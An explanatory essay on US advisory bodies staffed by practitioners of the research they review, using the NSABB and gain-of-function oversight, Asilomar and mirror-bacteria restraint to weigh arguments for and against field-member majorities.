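# Advisory Bodies Whose Members Work in the Field They Judge

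## What these advisory bodies do and who sits on them

An advisory body is a panel that studies a question for a government and recommends an answer, which an official or agency may adopt, change or ignore. Most members come from outside government because the panel is meant to provide knowledge that officials lack. US federal agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 264 of them, and the housing department had three.

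Some of these panels advise on research that could cause harm. The people who run, fund or supervise dangerous experiments usually understand them best, but strict rules would slow their work, make it more expensive and limit their freedom. Critics suspect that panels of such people favor loose rules, while defenders answer that outsiders cannot judge the hazard. In the United States, the argument has mostly concerned research on microbes that could cause a pandemic. Governments face the same choice between insiders and outsiders when they pick advisers on AI.

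### From question to decision

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The dispute is over the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. Supporters expect this work to help scientists anticipate how viruses will change, and critics fear that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic.

The government's handling of that dispute shows the usual path from question to decision. In October 2014 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) paused federal funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and opened a review of their risks and benefits. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel on the security of biological research, was to recommend how officials should evaluate proposals for such work, according to the *National Science Advisory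 Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds most of its research. The board reported in May 2016. OSTP issued guidance to all departments in January 2017, and HHS turned it into a working procedure in December. No other agency did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

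So the path took more than three years, and the board could not approve or stop an experiment at any point. It did not look at individual experiments. In February 2022, Pamela Silver, a Harvard biologist on the board, asked whether its new assignment would include reviewing how particular grants had won approval. The chair, Gerald Parker, replied that the board would assess policies, not grants (NSABB 2022 minutes).

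Officials can also act without waiting for a panel. In May 2025 the president ordered OSTP to tighten oversight of what he called dangerous gain-of-function research, and the next month NIH suspended funding for such projects. NIH told grant holders it would not accept requests for exceptions. Its page for the board lists no meetings in the five months before the order.

### Terms

Suppose a panel has to advise on whether laboratories may resume a set of bird-flu experiments.

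A *field member* is a panel member who does, funds or manages the kind of work under review, or recently did. On a panel reviewing bird-flu research, a virologist with a bird-flu laboratory is a field member, and so is the grants officer who funds that laboratory.

A *permissive finding* is a recommendation that allows more of the work, or attaches fewer conditions, than a stated alternative. For example, if a panel can recommend outside review either for every bird-flu experiment or only for those likely to make the virus spread better, the second recommendation is the permissive finding. Calling a finding permissive does not mean it is wrong or biased. Definitions can be permissive too. In 2016 the NSABB reserved the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" for experiments that could yield a microbe both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The Government Accountability Office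 (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, used the same phrase in *High Risk Research* (2026) for any change to a microbe's traits that could raise the risk of illness or death in people. A rule based on the GAO's definition would cover more experiments.

A *financial conflict of interest* is money that a member could gain or lose from the result. Our virologist has one, through shares in a company whose vaccine depends on the experiments. A *professional stake* is what a member could gain or lose in career, reputation, research freedom or standing with colleagues, apart from direct payment. Selling the shares would remove the virologist's financial conflict but not the professional stake, because ten years of papers and the work of three doctoral students would still depend on the method.

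An agency has a *funder's conflict* when it both pays for the work and runs or staffs the panel that judges it. NIH is the usual example because it funds pathogen research and also supplies the NSABB's staff. A member's disclosure form will not reveal this conflict, because it belongs to the agency.

### What US law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 after complaints that committees had multiplied and worked inconsistently and opaquely. A Senate report of the time warned that, without public scrutiny, "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision makers. The Act therefore limits committees to giving advice and leaves decisions to officials. Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe its other requirements. Each committee needs a charter, which its agency must refile every two years. The agency must announce meetings at least 15 days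 ahead, hold them in public unless it gives a written reason to close them, and keep the records open. A federal employee, the designated federal officer, calls each meeting, approves the agenda and attends.

The Act does not cover a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, and members may meet privately to gather facts or draft position papers. A working group can therefore write most of a report in private, as long as the full committee then deliberates on it in public.

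Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the viewpoints that members bring and the tasks the committee has to carry out. This requirement does not limit the share of members from any profession. The rule that implements the Act tells agencies to consider a cross-section of people who are "directly affected, interested, and qualified", so being affected by the rules under discussion counts as a reason to appoint someone. An agency must write a balance plan for a committee that it creates at its own discretion. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, only recommends such a plan for committees that a statute requires, including the NSABB.

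Ethics rules depend on how the agency classifies a member. A *representative* speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a union. Because representatives are expected to be partial, agencies do not check them for conflicts of interest. A *special government employee* serves for up to 130 days a year as an individual expert, with or without pay, and owes the government independent judgment. Special government employees must file financial disclosures and work with the agency to resolve any conflicts of interest. Most of the limits on regular officials' outside jobs and income do not apply to them, so a professor can keep a laboratory and its grants while serving.

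All voting members of the NSABB are in this group of individual experts. At the February 2022 meeting, an NIH official reminded them to disclose personal, professional and financial conflicts, and to recuse themselves (stand aside from an item while remaining on the board) whenever an issue could affect their interests or appear to. This rule works best when an item affects one member's project. When the item is a policy for a whole field, every member from that field has some stake in it, and consistent recusal would exclude them all from considering it.

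Committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private non-profit institution that agencies hire for studies, work under a separate section of the Act, which Congress added in 1997 after a federal appeals court ruled that the ordinary rules covered an Academy committee. Under that section, Academy committees are more independent of the agencies that fund them than federal committees are, and their deliberations are less public. The Academy picks the members, and the agency that pays may not manage or control the committee. The Academy must publish the members' names and short biographies and invite public comment on them. It must also make its best efforts to exclude anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless it judges the conflict unavoidable and promptly discloses it. Sessions that gather evidence from outsiders are normally open, but the committee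 may deliberate in private, and the public then gets only a brief summary.

### The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity

The board first met in June 2005. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* section directs the Secretary of HHS to establish it through the director of NIH, so the funder's conflict of interest comes from the law rather than from a choice by NIH. Under its April 2024 charter, the board advises both officials and other federal departments. An NIH employee serves as its designated federal officer, with the usual control over meetings and agendas. HHS budgeted a fifth of one person's working year for staff support.

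The Secretary may appoint up to 25 voting members, with expertise in fields such as biology, infectious disease, public health, ethics and national security. The charter lists 21 other possible areas, including virology, plant health, law enforcement, export controls and "public perspective". None of these areas has a reserved seat. A sister panel, the National Biodefense Science Board, does reserve seats. *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*, an autumn 2026 call for applicants issued by ASPR, the preparedness arm of HHS, allots four of the board's 13 voting seats to industry, four to academia and five to others, including a practising clinician and someone from a health consumers' organisation.

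In September 2026 NIH's page showed five voting members on the NSABB, where the charter allows 25:

- Rachel Levinson, the chair, directs national research initiatives at Arizona State University.
- Shannon Benjamin works on environmental health and safety at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.
- Karmella Haynes is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Georgia Tech and Emory.
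- Syra Madad runs the special pathogens programme of New York City's public hospitals.
- Dennis Metzger is an emeritus professor of immunology and microbial disease at Albany Medical College.

Only Metzger's title suggests pathogen research, so probably only one of the five does such research or recently did. Benjamin is a borderline case because in 2022 she managed research safety for high-containment laboratories at Boston University. Whether she counts as a field member depends on whether supervising the safety of the work counts as managing it. Titles are a rough guide, since they do not show what a laboratory studied or who paid for it.

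All five already sat on the board in February 2022, when it had 16 voting members. Sorted by job title, the two rosters look like this:

| Occupation | February 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or academic post in disease-causing microbes | 5 | 1 |
| Other laboratory life science | 2 | 1 |
| Research administration, safety or compliance | 4 | 2 |
| Other (hospitals, industry, ethics, government) | 5 | 1 |
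| Total | 16 | 5 |

The losses included the board's only professional ethicist, Alex John London, and Mark Denison, who held a chair in paediatrics and was also a professor of microbiology at Vanderbilt. The charter bases the quorum on the number of members actually appointed, so with five left, three could now conduct the board's business. Terms last up to four years, so unless HHS reappointed the five, their terms had ended by February 2026 and they remain only because the charter lets members stay until a successor arrives. The board's latest listed assignment is to advise on the risks of computational models in biology, including AI design tools, though none of the five holds a post in computing.

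It is unclear whether the board can still meet. Its charter was due to end on 7 April 2026 unless HHS renewed it. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) announced an earlier renewal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and NIH's *Office of the Director, Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026) did the same for a cancer research committee. No 2026 renewal notice for the NSABB has been found. Its absence is weak evidence of a lapse, because the rule NIH cited in 2018 concerns committees that agencies create at their own discretion.

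*Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 75 advisory committees that HHS ended in 2025, 49 of them at NIH. Its list, taken from the federal database as of October 2025, marks the NSABB as neither terminated nor inactive. If the charter did lapse in April, the board still exists in statute but cannot do business until HHS approves a new charter. NIH's page is out of date. In September it still named Taubenberger as acting head of the infectious disease institute, although John Powers had signed NIH's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) in that post in August. The last meeting the page lists took place in November 2024.

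### Two separate claims

Complaints about panels like the NSABB often include the claim that most members come from the field they judge. Anyone can check this by counting, but the answer depends on how broadly the field is defined. In February 2022, five of the NSABB's 16 members held posts in the study of disease-causing microbes, well short of a majority. Including those who worked in other life-science laboratories or in research administration, safety and compliance raises the count to 11.

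The other claim, that this membership changes what the panel recommends, can't be established from a roster. It would take evidence that different people, given the same question and facts, would have recommended something else. Members' job titles are a poor substitute for that evidence. At the February 2022 meeting, Kenneth Bernard, a retired Public Health Service admiral and former White House biodefense adviser, urged the board not to inhibit research in ways that would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. Silver, a laboratory scientist, was the member who asked about scrutinising past grants. The meeting lasted 67 minutes, so it is weak evidence about either of them, but a permissive finding from a board full of virologists would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from their stake in the work or from a sound reading of the evidence.

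## The case for filling them from the field

Defenders of panels like the NSABB think a permissive finding usually reflects a sound reading of the evidence. They argue that judging a hazard takes practical knowledge that people outside the field lack. A panel also has to weigh what the work is good for, and the people who do it know that best. Researchers follow rules more willingly when they trust the people who wrote them. Laboratory staff are also the first people exposed in an accident, so they have their own reasons to want safe rules.

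The case for giving virologists a vote depends mostly on the claim about hazards. If outsiders could judge the danger as well as virologists can, a panel of outsiders could learn about the benefits by calling virologists as witnesses, without giving them a vote.

### What outsiders cannot judge

The best-known defence of scientists judging one another is Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962). Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, compared science to a jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish it fastest when they work in sight of one another and each looks for gaps that their own pieces will fill. A supervisor who directed them all would limit the group to what one person can work out.

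Each scientist understands only a small part of science, but Polanyi argued that specialists can still share a standard because their areas of knowledge overlap. A scientist can judge work close to his own, his neighbours can judge work close to theirs, and agreement spreads in this way from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi concluded that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them".

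Polanyi thought that scientists could not write down much of this judgement and that apprentices pick it up from a master. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to pass improbably large amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists whom Polanyi asked could find no fault in the work. They ignored it anyway, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing, though an outsider with a checklist would probably have passed the paper.

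The argument so far concerns the merit of research and the choice of problems. Polanyi's tests of a contribution were plausibility, scientific value and originality, and an experiment could do well on all of them and still start an epidemic. Defenders of filling these bodies from the field must also claim that the feel for a subject that lets a physicist dismiss a bad result lets a virologist tell a dangerous experiment from one that only sounds alarming. That is believable for questions such as whether a mutation that matters in a dish will matter in an animal, but harder to believe for what other people will later do with a result. Polanyi himself recalled a BBC programme in January 1945 on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded. He told the story to show that nobody can steer science toward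 useful ends, but it is also a reason to doubt that scientists can foresee harmful uses.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked who should contribute to technical decisions that officials must make before scientists agree. They sorted people by what they have learned to do. Someone with *contributory expertise* knows enough to add to the science of a field. Someone with *interactional expertise* can hold a useful conversation with its practitioners but cannot do their work, like a sociologist who has spent years among physicists. *Referred expertise* is what a project manager brings from past research in a related field.

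Collins and Evans give scientists no special authority outside their specialism, so they would treat a chemist on a biosecurity panel as an ordinary citizen. But people without degrees can qualify as experts. Collins and Evans's main example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl landed on their hills. The farmers had long kept sheep near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant, and they knew how their animals behaved and how rainwater moved over the fells. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. By the same logic, a bird-flu panel would include technicians and biosafety officers alongside professors.

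Collins and Evans also argued that scientists at the centre of a dispute reach certainty slowly because they keep hearing their colleagues' counter-arguments, while everyone else learns about the dispute from summaries that leave out the doubts. If the same happens with hazards, a panel of outsiders could be too confident that something is dangerous or that it is safe.

Collins and Evans gave insiders the sole right to judge esoteric questions, such as whether anyone has detected gravitational waves, but denied that this right extends to science that directly affects the public. They also distinguished the rights of experts from the rights of people with a stake. On their view, a virologist who votes on how much risk a city should bear has the same standing as any other citizen.

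Practitioners have cast some doubt on their own foresight. In January 2023 the NSABB was about to recommend extra review for any experiment "reasonably anticipated" to turn a pathogen into a public health threat. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, objected to the wording because researchers often don't know what will happen when they start an experiment, as Greenfieldboyce reported for NPR in *Virologists defend their science as officials eye more oversight of risky experiments* (2023). If practitioners can't foresee the result, their advantage over outsiders is smaller than the argument requires. They probably still have some advantage, since someone who can't predict an outcome may know the range of likely ones quite well.

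Expertise has not produced agreement either. Carrie Wolinetz once ran the NIH office that administers the NSABB. In her Senate testimony, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), she said that despite years of discussion, experts consistently disagreed on a workable definition of biological research open to dangerous misuse, one that would not include too many harmless studies or miss risky ones.

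### What a ban would cost

The 156 virologists who signed *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023) in January 2023 worried that a panel that looked only at danger would stop nearly everything. The statement listed 23 viral diseases for which research had delivered a vaccine or a drug, and 22 useful gain-of-function experiments, such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin and altering a virus to treat melanoma. The signatories accepted that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits and that mechanisms should exist to prevent those. But they wanted "scientists with the relevant expertise", rather than legislators, to make the decisions, with oversight from Congress.

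The second list is less persuasive than its length suggests, because it includes work that nobody in this dispute wants to stop, such as using bacteria to make insulin. Two of the 22 entries clearly come from the disputed kind of work. One showed that H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals, and the other showed, years before COVID-19, that a bat coronavirus posed a danger to people. The benefit listed for each is a warning, not a vaccine or drug. Bahry (2023) replied in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that the risky subset of experiments has brought fewer benefits than the signers implied.

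Whether anyone used those warnings is a factual question, and the experimenters may not be the best people to answer it. A vaccine developer or an official who tracks flu strains would know whether the ferret results changed their own work.

Field knowledge matters more for working out what a rule will cover. In July 2026 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which states that in "clear cases" the potential benefits of research do not outweigh the risks. The policy bars federal funding for seven categories of work and appears to cover every pathogen, where earlier rules covered a narrower set. Violators can lose access to new federal life-science grants for five years, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

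ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, responded on 29 July that "the definitions are broad, the penalty for violation is high" (ASM, 2026). It predicted that the resulting ban would weaken the country's preparations for infectious disease, and it found the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, that he would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than prohibit the work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

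ASM represents people whose grants are at risk, so its alarm is predictable. The complaint about drafting has better support because people on the other side share it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research, said in an article carried by Huxiu that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects that funders suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work dealt with antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen. A tuberculosis researcher would have spotted this quickly if consulted. Officials may not have had help from the NSABB, which had apparently stopped meeting by then. But one or two specialists could have raised the point, so the episode is weak evidence that specialists should hold most of the seats.

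### Rules that researchers will keep

Much of a laboratory's safety depends on what people do when nobody is checking. According to Wolinetz, US biosafety practice for publicly funded research rests mainly on two documents, the NIH Guidelines of 1976 and a manual that NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first wrote in the 1980s. Neither is a regulation, but researchers often follow them as seriously as they would law. Hundreds of experts inside and outside government contributed to the manual, and an advisory committee debated the Guidelines in public and oversaw dozens of amendments. Defenders of drawing advisers from the field conclude that scientists follow rules that other scientists wrote.

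Wolinetz also offered a simpler, financial explanation for the high compliance. NIH makes its Guidelines a condition of its grants, and an institution that breaks them risks losing its federal funds. The requirement also covers work that NIH doesn't fund, if the institution receives NIH support for research of that kind. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of trust.

Her account of a later policy also complicates the argument. The government drew on years of expert advice, including the NSABB's, to write its rules on research that could be misused, but it limited them to 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. Researchers who worked with anything else could ignore both the rules and their purpose, and she warned of "checkbox compliance". But she credited the policy with making laboratories more alert to the risk.

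Outsiders have to trust the rules too, and a panel that reassures researchers may worry everyone else. Bahry argued that virologists had damaged public trust by prematurely playing down a possible laboratory origin for COVID-19. Specialists can distrust a panel too. When the 2026 policy created a new federal review board, the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked "who chooses who sits at the table" in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

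Exposure gives laboratory workers a reason to be careful that a distant official lacks, but it covers only part of the danger. An infected technician suffers all the harm from an accident that stops with her, but only a tiny share of the harm from one that starts a pandemic. Panel members are also more likely to be laboratory heads than technicians. At a 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He urged colleagues to accept some risk, even if five or ten people died, according to the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

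### Asilomar

Defenders can point to scientists who restrained themselves. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned the Stanford biologist Paul Berg. Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour-causing virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack urged him not to, and some months later Berg agreed to postpone the experiment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Berg's student Janet Mertz told *Distillations* magazine that she was afraid of having "created a monster that killed a million people".

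Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, soon became a general technique. In July 1974 Berg and other scientists, writing as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments. An international meeting followed at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. All five organisers were scientists, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

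The participants agreed that most of the work should resume behind barriers matched to its estimated risk, and the Asilomar Conference's summary statement set out four levels. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks under negative pressure and showered on the way out. Researchers were also to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The head of each laboratory had to explain the hazards to staff before work began. Some experiments had to wait, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins. These rules were looser than the pause but stricter than the conditions biologists had worked under in 1973.

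Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can act against their immediate interest. Berg gave up his experiment four years before the meeting, and before legislators took an interest. The later steps were less voluntary. Wolinetz noted that people often cite the NIH Guidelines as self-regulation, but that scientists faced heavy pressure to create oversight or see the technology banned.

It is weaker evidence that the people doing the work know its hazards. The participants admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that molecular biologists did not generally study this and would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology. According to the review *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, many of the early experimenters were biochemists with less experience of biological risk than microbiologists. Some of the relevant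 expertise lay in neighbouring fields, as Polanyi's chain of overlapping specialists would suggest.

The organisers also left out deliberate misuse. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), they knew that many attendees worried about biological weapons, but they expected the subject to provoke alarm and ruled it out on the ground that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". A defender can reply that misuse calls for a different kind of expert, and that the remedy is to add security specialists and keep the biologists. The NSABB's charter provides for both. Adding specialists fixes the membership, but it does not settle who decides what the panel discusses.

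### Mirror bacteria

Scientists may also have had little to lose by showing restraint in 1975, when recombinant DNA had no practical uses yet and few people had built careers on it. Large sums of venture capital entered biotechnology later, and the South Seattle Emerald article casts doubt on whether anyone could repeat the meeting now that nearly everyone involved has a financial stake in the results.

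A more recent case partly answers that doubt. In every known organism, proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against one, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. The first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. Immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists signed alongside the synthetic biologists, so the group had the expertise in neighbouring fields that the Asilomar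 participants had said they lacked.

Adamala and the others who had worked toward mirror cells are members of the field by any definition, and they recommended the strictest rule available. They gave up a real research goal, but the signers estimated that it was at least a decade away, and few laboratories depended on it. Their recommendation also did not cover research on individual mirror molecules, some of which could be useful as drugs. The 2026 policy bars federal money for mirror life. Scientists disagree about the ban, Huxiu reported, and no government has yet prohibited the research by law.

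Virology is a better test of whether experts will accept limits on their own field, because thousands of careers already depend on it. Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in the Netherlands made bird flu more contagious in animals in 2011, told Greenfieldboyce that the NSABB's 2023 proposals would substantially delay crucial research. But the American Society for Microbiology, his field's main society in the United States, urged agencies to adopt them swiftly. The proposals would have brought more experiments under a system that had selected only three lines of research for extra scrutiny since 2017. In 2026, though, the society opposed outright bans.

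## The case that field majorities favour permissive rules

Critics of these panels can agree with defenders that virologists know viruses best and sincerely want safe laboratories, and still expect a panel of virologists to recommend looser rules than other capable people would. This could happen without any member lying or deliberately protecting a grant.

Psychologists use the term motivated cognition for the way people's goals and desires affect their reasoning. *Subconscious value influences on science* (2025) presents it as a plausible but unproven account of how scientists' interests can affect their conclusions without their noticing. Good intentions may not prevent this. *Deep Professionalism* (2024), an article on doctors' conflicts of interest, cites a study of 400 managers in which those with an inflated sense of their own professionalism were more willing to accept conflicts of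 interest, because they believed they could resist the influence. Disclosure rules have a similar weakness, because members can report only the interests they recognise.

Several of the best-known critics are scientists. Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and David Relman, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases and former NSABB member, sent the board their objections. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, advised on a Senate bill that would move decisions about this research from NIH to an independent board. Ebright's colleague Bryce Nickels, who co-founded the campaign group Biosafety Now, told the magazine that "a group of insiders" had made policy for years with the aim of not hindering research. As a result, he thought, even people who wanted stronger standards proposed weak ones.

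### Careers and grants

When the government paused gain-of-function funding in 2014, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists who had sat on the NSABB, sent the board their objections. They wrote that a long pause would hurt the careers of the scientists involved, lead students to move to other problems, and deter bright newcomers from entering a controversial field. They added that the pause could leave humanity more exposed to pandemics, because nobody would gather the missing information (NSABB, *Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments*, 2016).

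Mark Denison, the Vanderbilt coronavirus researcher who later joined the board, made a similar case as an invited speaker at its January 2016 meeting. His slides appear in Berns and Kanabrocki (2016), *Discussion of NSABB Preliminary Findings and Draft Recommendations*. Denison warned of a "potential loss of fields of research" and of telling young investigators that the work was a dangerous career. Under the board's draft, proposals that failed its criteria should not receive funding. Denison wanted reviewers to consider such proposals case by case and perhaps modify them, which would be more permissive.

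Denison, Imperiale and Casadevall were open about what their field stood to lose. People who have spent their lives on a subject tend to believe that everyone suffers when researchers leave it, and sometimes they are right. But when that belief and a member's own interest lead to the same recommendation, the member has little reason to notice the interest.

Agencies have a similar problem. The Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama said that NIH tries both to promote research and to stop dangerous research, and that these aims sometimes conflict (reported in *Lab Manager*). In *Antipodal Biosecurity* (2014), the political scientists Frank Smith and Adam Kamradt-Scott wrote that scientists prefer self-regulation "like most special interest groups", and that agencies risk losing public trust if researchers from the field under review fill their oversight systems.

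A funder's conflict of interest doesn't always lead to approval. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, one of the scientists who made bird flu spread between mammals, told the January 2016 meeting about a federal review of his own grant. Reviewers from eight agencies, assembled by HHS, which was to fund the work, accepted most of the proposal. But they barred federal money for one set of experiments, in which he would have passed weakened viruses through ferrets until they regained the ability to spread. The reviewers thought such viruses were unlikely to arise naturally and that safer methods could answer the question. Lipsitch objected that such reviews were held in private and, according to one participant, without any numerical estimate of risk.

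### Familiarity and who stays

Palmer told Lab Manager that unchecked self-governance by scientists could lead to a "culture of invincibility over time". Years of safe work reveal little about the risk of rare accidents, though they can seem like evidence that the work is safe. Figures from Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that NIH hired to assess the risks and benefits, imply a 0.015% chance per laboratory per year that someone catches a modified bird-flu virus. At that rate, 99.7% of laboratories would go 20 years without an infection. If the true rate were ten times higher, 97% still would, so almost all laboratory heads would have the same reassuring experience at either rate.

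Working in a laboratory also teaches people little about mistakes that show up elsewhere. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) unknowingly sent a sample contaminated with H5N1 to an Agriculture Department laboratory. The army's Dugway site in Utah shipped live anthrax to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries. Lipsitch complained that Gryphon's model assumed that infections would begin inside the high-containment laboratory doing the work. Asking specialists and outsiders to rate the same hazards would directly test whether familiarity lowers people's estimates.

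Self-selection could produce a lenient panel even if no member's views changed. Scientists who think an experiment too dangerous are unlikely to build a laboratory around it, and some who come to think so give it up, as Kate Adamala did with mirror cells. A panel drawn from those who remain is missing many of the people most worried about the hazard. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins who co-founded a project to sequence influenza genomes, wrote to the board in 2016 as a "former influenza researcher". He considered the benefits of gain-of-function work minimal and wanted a permanent ban. He didn't say that danger had driven him from the field, so his case shows only that some people who know flu well would not count as field members. Because the definition of a field member includes the phrase "or recently did", some people who leave would still count for a few years.

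Rules also drive people away. Seema Lakdawala, a flu virologist now at Emory University, cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in 2015, after a period of scrutiny that she likened to a witch hunt. She told Undark that virologists now avoid experiments that may matter for public health. Those who put up with the scrutiny probably value the work more than those who leave, so stricter rules could leave behind a group more committed to it.

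Self-selection probably matters less for the NSABB than critics suggest. Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest experiments. Most virologists have never chosen to do them, so a virologist appointed to the board will rarely be someone who has already accepted the danger.

### Colleagues

A panel member who votes for strict rules goes back to a department, a grant committee and conferences full of people who must follow those rules. In July 2014 Lipsitch and about 20 others, meeting as the Cambridge Working Group, called for a careful assessment of risks and benefits before such experiments went ahead. Their statement did not ask for a moratorium, but on a podcast that month sponsored by the American Society for Microbiology, Dickson Despommier of Columbia University wondered whether the group was "reactionary" and "McCarthy-like" in its view of science.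 A young virologist who heard the exchange could reasonably have concluded that even a mild request could hurt their standing in the field.

Pressure also comes from the other side. Felicia Goodrum told Undark that many virologists hesitated to speak in public because they feared harassment, including messages saying that they should be dead. Both kinds of hostility discourage honesty, but strangers' abuse follows public statements, whereas colleagues' opinions matter most in small meetings that colleagues attend or will hear about. Colleagues also do not prevent all dissent. Imperiale signed both the Cambridge statement and the rival one from Scientists for Science, a group that expressed confidence in existing safety standards. Records of how panel members with and without such ties voted would show whether the ties matter.

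### The question and the missing people

The question a panel is given can presuppose part of the answer. The NSABB was asked to advise on how to evaluate proposals, which assumed that some would pass. When HHS adopted its procedure in 2017, the board's chair, Samuel Stanley, praised the recognition that the default for such research is a rigorous evaluation rather than "no". Under a default of "no", researchers would have to persuade someone to make an exception.

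The board had also set out to decide whether some studies should never take place. Lipsitch wrote that the board avoided the question in its draft by saying only that studies were unacceptable if the benefits did not justify the risks. He also objected that Gryphon treated the risk of working with the 1918 flu virus as acceptable and measured other experiments against it. Members who work in the field are likely to find this baseline natural, because laboratories already do that work.

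The people who would suffer most from a pandemic have no seat on the board. Lynn Klotz, a scientist who sent the board several comments, multiplied Gryphon's figures to show how the harm is distributed. The chance of a laboratory infection with modified bird flu is 0.015% a year, and the chance that one infection escapes local control is 0.4%. A pandemic that infected a quarter of seven billion people and killed 5% of those infected would cause nearly 90 million deaths. Multiplying these gives about 54 expected deaths per laboratory per year, although in nearly all years nobody would die. The expected deaths from the laboratory infection itself are 0.015% times 5%, or 0.0000075 a year. Laboratory staff therefore bear about one seven-millionth of the expected harm.

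Experts dispute the inputs. Lipsitch thought several of them were far too low, and some virologists had accused him of overstating laboratory risks in earlier work. But changing the infection rate would not change the worker's share, because the rate affects both totals in the same proportion.

Lipsitch argued on ethical grounds that the research imposed a risk on people who had not consented and would gain little, because most of the claimed benefits were expensive vaccines and drugs that poor countries would receive late or never. Beth Willis, who had recently chaired a citizens' committee on the high-containment laboratories in Frederick, Maryland, told the January 2016 meeting that it was new for a member of the public to join such a discussion. She asked for people at risk to take part in decisions.

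### Knowing viruses and estimating risk

Early in 2015 Relman and Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate and chief scientific officer of New England Biolabs, wrote to Stanley about the NSABB-led review. They called the board's members highly qualified in their own fields, but their main complaint was that the members had little experience of formal risk assessment. They wanted specialists in it to become "an integral part of the process", according to CIDRAP News' *Experts air concerns about federal gain-of-function review*. They also wrote that NIH appeared to have a conflict of interest, because it funded most gain-of-function work, oversaw the board and was about to hire the risk assessors. They asked for more transparency, a slower timetable and a role for other countries.

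Relman and Roberts already thought the bird-flu experiments carried a significant risk for little apparent benefit, though they said they would change their minds if the review showed otherwise. Whatever their motives, their point about skills is serious, because estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic requires knowing how often staff make mistakes and how outbreaks grow, as well as what a mutation does.

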